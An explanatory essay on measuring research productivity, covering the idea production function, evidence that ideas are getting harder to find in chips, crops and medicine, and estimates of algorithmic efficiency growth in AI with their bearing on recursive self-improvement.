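# Research productivity in AI labs: how to measure it, and whether automated research speeds up AI progress

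## What research productivity is, and what it can tell us about AI progress

Research productivity is the amount of progress per unit of research effort. Economists measure it by dividing the growth rate of whatever the research improves (crop yields, chip density, the output of a whole economy) by the research effort. It falls over time in most fields where they have measured it, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

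The measure matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI systems. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Claude writes 80 per cent of the code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, takes that figure from Anthropic's own report, along with the finding that code output per person has reached eight times its earlier level. Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily make Claude models improve eight times as fast, because engineers still wait for experiments to finish and may use the extra code to try ideas that were previously too low a priority. Working out how much the extra code speeds up progress requires a measure of progress, a measure of effort and a rule that connects them.

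### Where AI progress comes from

A model's abilities depend on the computing power ("compute") used to train it, the training data, and the algorithms, meaning the model's design and training methods. A lab can therefore get a better model by buying more chips, collecting better data, or finding methods that get more out of the same chips.

Research on methods improves algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. The paper's simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

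A lab that trains an old design on ten times as many chips gets a better model without new research, so crediting the gain to its researchers would overstate their productivity. Measuring algorithmic progress separately from growth in chips avoids this mistake, but the two are never fully separate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

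### The idea production function

Economists connect effort to progress with an equation that they call the idea production function. The version here goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

new ideas = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level already reached, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. "New ideas" is the amount by which A rises in a year, not a literal count of ideas. R is research effort, which combines people, the compute they use for experiments, and the compute that runs AI research agents into one quantity.

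The two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to effort. It accounts for crowding, which happens when people repeat one another's experiments or when the best problems already have someone working on them. Doubling effort doubles the number of new ideas in the same year if λ = 1, but produces only about 1.4 times as many if λ = 0.5.

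β (beta) captures how much harder ideas get to find as the level rises. Existing knowledge helps, since researchers start from tools that their predecessors lacked, and it also hinders, since their predecessors took the easy finds. At β = 0 the help is so strong that new ideas rise in proportion to A. At β = 1 help and hindrance cancel out, and a given effort adds the same absolute amount whatever the level. Above 1, the same effort adds less and less. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, is careful about what "harder" means here: for any β above zero, *proportional* improvements get harder. Researchers can add to A as fast as ever and still see growth slow down, because the same addition is a smaller percentage of a larger A.

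Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns it into a statement about growth:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Research productivity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by research effort, R. If a lab doubles its effort and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

The definition can seem odd because research productivity can fall even when each researcher's output stays the same. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the Roots of Progress website, illustrates the objection with a sales team. Five salespeople close $1 million of sales each. A year later there are ten, each still closes $1 million, and the company has kept up its growth rate of 100 per cent a year. Growth per salesperson has halved, but that measure would make little sense to a head of sales. Economists divide growth by effort when studying research because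 they want to know whether steady percentage growth needs an ever larger workforce. A fall in research productivity therefore doesn't show that researchers have become worse at their work. The essay stresses that it doesn't imply stagnation either, so long as effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

Research productivity is also a residual, meaning what remains after dividing growth by whatever research effort was counted. The choice of what to count matters more for AI than for farming or medicine. If AI agents at a lab come to do as much research as its 100 human researchers, and growth in algorithmic efficiency rises by half, research productivity per human researcher rises by 50 per cent. But total research effort has doubled, so productivity measured against it falls by 25 per cent. The 50 per cent rise is therefore not a sign that ideas have become easier to find, because it leaves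 the agents out of research effort.

### Does constant effort give constant growth?

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model sets β to zero. According to Jones, its key assumption is that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to research effort. A constant number of researchers then produces constant exponential growth, and adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Romer chose this form partly for convenience. He conceded in the paper, in a passage that *Draft for comment* quotes, that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

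Jones objected in 1995 that the assumption did not fit the data. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year in 1950 would have been growing at about 10 per cent by 1987, but actual growth came nowhere near that. Jones therefore allowed β to be greater than zero, and Bloom and co-authors later found that research productivity was falling in fields from semiconductors to medicine.

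A small example shows how much β affects growth. A lab with λ = 1 starts with an algorithmic efficiency of 1 and holds its effort fixed at one unit. If β = 0, each year's new ideas equal the level already reached, so efficiency goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If β = 1, each year adds one, so efficiency goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50, then 33, then 25. To keep efficiency doubling when β = 1, the lab has to double its effort every year. An outside observer would then see steady progress even though research productivity was halving every year.

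In general, the growth rate of A is constant when R^λ grows as fast as A^β. The long-run growth rate of A then equals λ/β times the growth rate of effort. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to research effort. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort. Jones (2022) states the equivalent result for whole economies, where long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and a large but constant effort cannot sustain growth.

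### Faster tasks, faster labs and self-sustaining acceleration

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that researchers finish their tasks faster, that a lab as a whole is progressing faster, or that the acceleration sustains itself. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A timed comparison of people working with and without AI can show that AI speeds up particular tasks, but not that it speeds up the lab's research as a whole. Once AI has made coding faster, work that AI does not speed up takes a larger share of researchers' time, and experiments still wait for the same chips. Showing that the lab is faster requires evidence that algorithmic efficiency, or the capability of the lab's models, is growing faster than it would have without AI.

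Even a real speed-up of the lab can fade. The earlier lab with β = 1 doubles both its research effort and its algorithmic efficiency every year. Suppose AI agents then cause a one-time, permanent doubling of research effort on top of the usual growth. Annual growth in efficiency jumps from 100 per cent to 200 per cent, falls to 133 per cent the following year, then to 114 and 107, and drifts back towards 100. The lab ends up with nearly twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had, which puts it about a year ahead of its old path. The gain is substantial, but an observer who looked only at the first year could easily mistake it for the start of a runaway process.

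Self-sustaining acceleration is the much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean that AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI capabilities accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In the equation, the growth rate of A is higher when A is higher, with those inputs held fixed. No frontier lab has held them fixed, as staff and chips have both multiplied in recent years. A rising growth curve alone therefore cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, so economists have to work from estimates of the elasticities instead.

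### Good's argument and the meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Many people expect self-sustaining acceleration to follow as soon as AI can do all of AI research. Cunningham (2026) begins *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the vocabulary, with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who made this argument in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

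Good's argument holds until its last step. Machines could keep designing better machines while each gain is smaller, or takes longer to find, than the one before. The argument needs a further premise, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This claim about returns to research may be true of AI, but it does not follow from Good's definition of the machine.

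The idea production function shows that fully automating research doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because the outcome also depends on β. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, because more efficient AI means more or better agents on the same hardware. With λ = 1 again and β = 2, each year's new ideas come to A × 1/A, which is always 1. Efficiency runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so its growth rate falls even though every improvement adds to research effort. With β = 0.5, the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Good's argument using a fuller model, in which acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. They add that a bottleneck could weaken the loop even if returns start out high.

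Fully automated research can also be slow. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes, uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". Removing the humans would raise productivity only at a later milestone, "supremacy". A lab that had just reached adequacy could therefore make slower progress without people than with them.

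The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) blurs these distinctions because people use it in several senses, as a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, describes. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. RSI in the loosest sense has been under way for years, but Favaro and Clark acknowledge that it has not yet arrived in their sense. Who does the work is a separate question from how fast progress accelerates, so neither full autonomy nor faster-than-exponential growth implies the other. In a June 2026 newsletter, Clark used the term for both a "maximalist" version, the autonomous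 successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity.

The technical literature also uses terms inconsistently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-" terms applied to everything from a system that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, so automation speeds up progress by definition. It is better to define automation by the work that AI takes over from people, and to measure its effect on progress separately. For a similar reason, the METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

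There will probably be no single date on which to check whether automated research has sped up AI progress. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, predicts that automation will come gradually and almost entirely out of public view, which would leave outsiders to infer its effects from what the labs publish. It makes sense to start outside AI, where decades of data show how research productivity usually changes over time. For AI itself, the next steps are to choose a measure of output, add up the effort, correct both for the labour that AI supplies, and only then test whether a lab's progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause.

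## Whether ideas are getting harder to find outside AI

Growth models in Paul Romer's tradition assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption on computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. It found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case, usually by several per cent a year. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, reached the same conclusion.

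### Turning spending into researchers

Bloom and colleagues start with a technology whose rate of improvement can be measured, and with the money that firms and governments spend on research to improve it. They divide that spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. They then divide the rate of improvement by this number and track the ratio over the decades.

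Spending has to be divided by wages because wages rise as an economy grows. Suppose a research institute employs 100 people at $50,000 each, and thirty years later employs 100 people at $100,000 each, while consumer prices have stayed the same. Its budget has doubled in real terms. If its technology still improves by 2 per cent a year, dividing growth by the budget would show research productivity halving, although the same number of people are achieving the same rate of improvement. Dividing the budget by the wage first correctly shows no change in productivity.

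The conversion also adjusts for differences in talent. If the best researchers are hired first, later recruits will tend to earn less, so each will add less than one effective researcher to the total. The conversion counts spending on equipment and materials as the number of researchers that money would have paid for.

For the wage, the four economists use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They acknowledge that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the series may understate how fast pay has risen for a given level of ability. That would exaggerate the growth in research effort. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead.

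### Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is equivalent to growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, a rate that Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the period.

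The same 35 per cent annual growth in chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as at the start of the period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

The figures look less dramatic given how much chips improved. Density doubled between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Research productivity fell quickly partly because density doubled so many times. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that the steep fall in semiconductors may result from the rapid expansion of semiconductor research.

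The size of the fall depends on which research counts. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent in 2010, so much of its later budget may have had little to do with fitting more transistors on chips. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the fall to a factor of 8, or 4.8 per cent a year, while a broader count gives a factor of 26. Using Intel's budget alone gives a factor of 347, but this mostly reflects the error of following one successful firm, since Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Leaving out the firms that dominated the early years would repeat this error on a larger scale, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include companies such as Fairchild that are no longer well known.

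They also assume that crowding causes no loss (λ = 1 in the idea production function). If this assumption is relaxed, research productivity still falls, but by less. Even if only half the growth in effort counted, an adjustment they consider extreme, research productivity in chips would still have fallen by 3.4 per cent a year.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the US economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise in fields with very different rates of progress. The table gives a selection of their results.

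| Case | Measure of output | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | −9.9% |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | −7.3% |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6-fold | −6.1% |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 11-fold | −3.4% |
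| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number of drugs approved | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold | −5.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | −7.2% |
| US economy since the 1930s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23-fold | −5.1% |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. The table counts only research on the seeds themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. Adding research on pesticides and herbicides reduces the decline in research productivity to between 3.3 and 6.2 per cent a year for corn, soybeans and wheat, and turns it into a rise of 1.3 per cent a year for cotton. An OECD volume describes further evidence, reviewed by the economist Matt Clancy, that agricultural progress in the United States has slowed on broader measures than yields, and that neither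 climate change nor pests easily explain the slowdown.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, rather than by the growth rate of that number, because the number is about the same as it was decades ago. Research productivity on this measure had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of 5.

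Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough, so for cancer and heart disease the economists estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. Data on research spending by disease is hard to find, so they measured effort by counting publications. The table uses reports of clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than 8 per clinical trial report in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Counting all cancer publications instead reduces the decline to 0.6 per cent a year, so the cancer result depends heavily on using clinical trials to measure effort.

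For publicly traded companies, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by the company's growth, for example in sales. Research productivity declined in more than 85 per cent of the sample, by about 10 per cent a year on average. They consider these data worse than those for chips or crops, but the sample reduces the risk that their results come from having picked unusual technologies.

The figures for the whole economy use growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has grown 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, and slower TFP growth contributes less than a factor of two.

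The industry cases and the national figures each address a weakness in the other. National figures could mislead if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. If both double, each product has no more people working on it than before, so there is no reason to expect any product to improve faster. Studying one technology at a time rules out that explanation for the technologies studied. The weakness of the cases is that research could be becoming less productive in every old field while new fields keep the economy as a whole supplied with ideas. The national figures address that possibility. The pattern also appears outside the United States, according to the blog Nintil, which cites a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) that used the same method.

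### Why percentage growth?

In *Should-Read*, a short blog comment, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) accepted that progress is getting harder in the "level-log specification" that the paper adopts, but asked why that should be the benchmark. The specification compares the level of research effort (the number of people at work) with the change in the logarithm of the technology (its percentage growth). Other comparisons reverse the result for computer chips.

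In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues measure progress by the number of transistors added to a chip per year. That number was about 1.16 million times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing that increase by the 18-fold increase in researchers gives a 64,000-fold rise in research productivity, whereas Bloom and colleagues used the same data to calculate an 18-fold fall.

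Bloom and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call their unit of ideas "just a convenient definition" and concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They chose percentages because they were testing Romer's assumption, which is about percentage growth and cannot be tested by counting the transistors added.

That is a good answer for growth theory, but it narrows what the finding means for everyone else. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, notes that the paper is more widely known for the striking rise in R&D effort than for its test of growth models. Guzey and colleagues complain that the four economists encouraged the looser reading when they wrote in a management magazine that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". The complaint is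 fair, because the data show that a percentage point of growth takes more researchers than it used to, which could be true even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever.

### Do the cases measure the same thing?

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of output changes from case to case. The paper measures progress in chips and crops by percentage growth but progress in medicine by years of life gained, on the grounds that life expectancy rises in a straight line. The critics point out that crop yields also rose in a straight line, yet the paper used percentages for them. They worry that an economist who always picks the definition that makes past output look steady will find falling research productivity whenever the number of researchers has grown, whatever happened to the technology.

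The definition of research productivity matters more the further a technology has improved. Switching from percentage to absolute gains changes the result by the ratio of the final level to the starting level. For transistors that ratio is over a million, so the choice determines whether measured productivity falls or rises. Crop yields only doubled, so the switch would shrink the measured fall by a factor of about two, which is small beside a 23-fold increase in research on corn seed. In medicine, productivity looks better when measured in years of life gained than in percentage gains, because an extra year is a smaller percentage of a longer life.

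Guzey and colleagues prefer a third definition for medicine. The risk of dying increases steeply with age, so they think each additional year of life probably takes more ideas than the last. Giving later years more weight for this reason turns the fall in medical research productivity into a 1.2-fold rise between 1975 and 2006. Their assumption about ageing is plausible, but Bloom and colleagues want to know whether an extra year of life takes more research than it used to, and the weighting already assumes that it does.

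More fundamentally, the critics doubt that case studies can settle the matter. Someone studying computing a century earlier would have looked at mechanical gears or relays, found diminishing returns, and missed the transistor. Nicholas Bloom seems to agree. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which the critics quote, he calls it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down, and says the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this.

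The argument therefore rests on the national figures, and Guzey and colleagues regard TFP as a terrible measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues accept that it has flaws. TFP can grow, for instance, when workers and capital move to better-run firms, without any new technology. But if research productivity had stayed constant, 23 times the research effort would now be improving technology 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. Even if the rate then was only 1 per cent a year, it would be 23 per cent today. TFP may well miss a good deal of innovation, but it is hard to believe that it misses enough to hide growth that fast.

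### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort and economic growth, not ideas themselves, and infer that ideas have become harder to find. Ideas could instead have become harder to turn into economic growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that they might just be harder to sell.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) split the process in two. They measured ideas by patents, and linked US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. They found no general decline in the first half of the process, from research to patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by about 2.5 per cent at the start of the period and by about 4.6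 per cent near the end.

Earlier studies found that patents per research dollar were falling, which Fort and colleagues explain by the kinds of companies studied. Much of the earlier work relied on publicly traded companies, whose patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Those companies' share of US patents also fell, from 63 to 55 per cent. Researchers often studied manufacturers too, but their share of patents fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s, as firms in services, wholesale and information accounted for more.

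The second half of the process, from patents to growth, also held up within firms. At a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. But the growth that was common to all patenting firms and not explained by their own patents declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping competitors out.

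Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and patents vary enormously in value. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both rose relative to R&D spending over the whole period, although breakthrough patents surged and then fell back during it. The results are also correlations, and a firm may raise its research budget because it already has a promising invention.

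Their use of consumer prices instead of wages to adjust R&D spending narrows the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues. When skilled wages rise faster than prices, spending adjusted for prices grows faster than the number of researchers it could hire, so patents per effective researcher would have risen even more than patents per dollar.

The difference comes mainly from the measure of output. Fort and colleagues count new patents, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. Suppose an industry with 1,000 patents adds 100, which is growth of 10 per cent. Later it has 10,000 patents and the same number of researchers add 150, which is growth of 1.5 per cent. Patents per researcher have risen by half, but research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense has fallen by 85 per cent. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not guarantee a faster growth rate of ideas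 when R&D rises. They find that the total US stock of patents has been growing at an increasing rate. But for research productivity to stay constant, that rate would have to rise in proportion to research effort, and R&D spending in their data nearly tripled.

The two papers can both be right about their own measurements. They disagree about why economic growth has stayed flat while research has risen, and therefore about the remedy. More researchers can make up the difference if research itself yields less, but they may not if something stops ideas from turning into growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the policy organisation where one of the authors works, applies this point to hopes that AI will do the work of many additional researchers. The objection is strongest against the national figures and weaker against the chip and crop cases, where output is a physical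 quantity that counts whether or not anyone profits from it.

### Talent, training and equipment

Perhaps ideas are as easy to find as ever, but the average researcher is less productive. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that average productivity falls as research draws in workers who would otherwise have gone into production, because later entrants are less talented at research than the first. This decline lasts only as long as research keeps taking a larger share of the workforce.

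Dividing spending by the wage should already correct for some of any decline in average researcher quality, because weaker researchers who earn less count for less. The correction fails to the extent that pay doesn't track research ability. Even so, a decline in quality is unlikely to explain the whole fall in research productivity. In semiconductors, average quality would have had to drop to an eighteenth of its former level.

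Longer training is a different sort of explanation, because it is one of the reasons ideas get harder to find. Benjamin Jones (2009), whose work both papers discuss, found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and were working in larger teams. He concluded that people need to learn more before reaching the frontier of their field. Better schools might reduce that burden, but it grows as knowledge accumulates.

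Researchers may also lack equipment. Growiec and co-authors (2022), among others, propose that research labour and research capital complement each other, so a shortage of capital limits what researchers can produce. The calculations by Bloom and colleagues would not show this, because they convert salaries and laboratory equipment into the same unit. A research programme that hired many more people without enough equipment for them would appear to be running out of ideas.

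### Growth with falling research productivity

A steady rate of progress therefore needs a growing research effort. In the 2020 version of their paper, in a line that Guzey and colleagues quote, the four economists calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same rate of economic growth. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a 2017 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the same need for growing effort in computers, medicine and the major crops.

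*Draft for comment* argues that growth can continue even as research productivity falls. Chip density, for example, kept doubling for more than four decades because firms kept hiring researchers. Growth is threatened when research effort can no longer expand, for instance because the population stops growing or everyone suited to research already works in it.

In all of these cases, the extra researchers had to come from somewhere else. Higher corn yields did not produce more agronomists, and although faster computers help chip designers, firms still had to recruit and pay 18 times as many effective researchers. That would change if a technology could do its own research. Each doubling of chip density took about 14 per cent more research effort than the last. If each doubling had also supplied 14 per cent more effort, Moore's Law could have continued at the same pace with no new hiring, and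 if it had supplied more than that, progress would have accelerated. We can tell from the historical data how fast the required effort grew, but not how much effort a technology would supply if it could do the research itself.

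## Choosing a measure of what AI research produces

AI has no agreed physical measure of output like the number of transistors on a chip or the weight of a corn harvest. The closest equivalent is algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers also track the length of the tasks that models can complete and scores that combine many tests. Both are easier to measure, but they also rise when a lab buys more chips.

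### Inferring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by working out how much of a capability gain came from extra training compute and attributing the rest to better methods and data.

Suppose a lab knows that training with ten times the compute, using the same methods, adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. A year later it trains a new model with ten times the compute, and the score rises by 15 points. The extra compute accounts for 10 of those points. Getting the other 5 from compute alone would have required multiplying it by a further 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, so algorithmic efficiency rose by about the same factor.

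Lowering the assumed effect of compute by a fifth more than doubles the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. If ten times the compute adds 8 points instead of 10, then 7 points are left over, and each of them would take more compute to match. Algorithmic efficiency would have risen by a factor of 10^(7/8), or about 7.5.

The calculation also requires knowing how much compute went into each model. Labs have become more secretive about this, and Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain.

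### Why estimates range from 3 to 10 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and started from a standard formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

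N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as enlarging N and D by fixed percentages every year, and estimated those percentages from the data. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the two percentages together give the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency nearly tripled each year.

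Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since conceded that the formula has a serious weakness, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

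The 2024 figure also leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) captured some of those gains in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by measuring capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 per cent when methods stay the same. Time horizons had grown much faster than extra compute could explain, and the remaining growth implied that algorithmic efficiency was rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a confidence interval from 2 to 37.

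*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives another estimate, a factor of 6 a year. The researchers combined scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one measure of capability, and used three generations of Llama models to estimate the effect of compute. The first generation implied progress by a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Extra compute seemed to improve the Llama 3.1 models less, so the researchers credited more of the overall gain to methods. Once they also included the uncertainty within each family, the plausible range was 1 to 50. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

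Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is 10 times a year for all of training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He chose this figure by judgement after reviewing the published estimates, none of which fully captures post-training, and he says it might change from day to day. The estimates across these publications also cover different years and stages of training and measure capability in different ways, so the rise from 3 to 10 is not evidence that progress has accelerated.

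### The frontier and catching up

Some estimates are much higher because they measure something different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached or exceeded that capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

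This measures how much less compute it takes to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and took only 3 per cent of the compute. The saving looks so large partly because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach known capabilities, but a lab at the frontier has no larger model to learn from.

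Close release dates can also easily distort catch-up rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, by Ho's figures. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, over a year. Ho treats such results as outliers.

Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, discusses three estimates that each put the improvement at roughly three- or fourfold per year. Two measure training efficiency, while the third measures the cost of running a finished model, and the essay attributes most of that third gain to distillation. The rate at the frontier is the relevant figure for a leading lab's research productivity. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could afford a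 capability that only the leaders now have.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even the lower estimates seem high compared with how much the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, theirs should differ by a factor of about a million, yet Ho notes that their designs are not very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to account for unexplained gains in training efficiency. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, they made training 7.9 times as efficient.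 Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so studies that multiply individual results can overstate the total. Adding published estimates for improvements the team didn't test brought the gain to about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and his co-authors' 2024 analysis had implied for 2012 to 2023.

Much of the gap may come from the small size of the experiments. When Gundlach and his colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Better balancing model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. With the smaller improvements, the total gain was about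 3,360-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as pretraining efficiency growing by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. The current version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives 2.1 for the frontier.

Measured efficiency can rise without any new discovery, so it can overstate research productivity. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. If it saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs, a lab that buys more chips in 2023 and uses them for a larger run will appear to have better algorithms than it had in 2022.

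The measured rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and his colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is.

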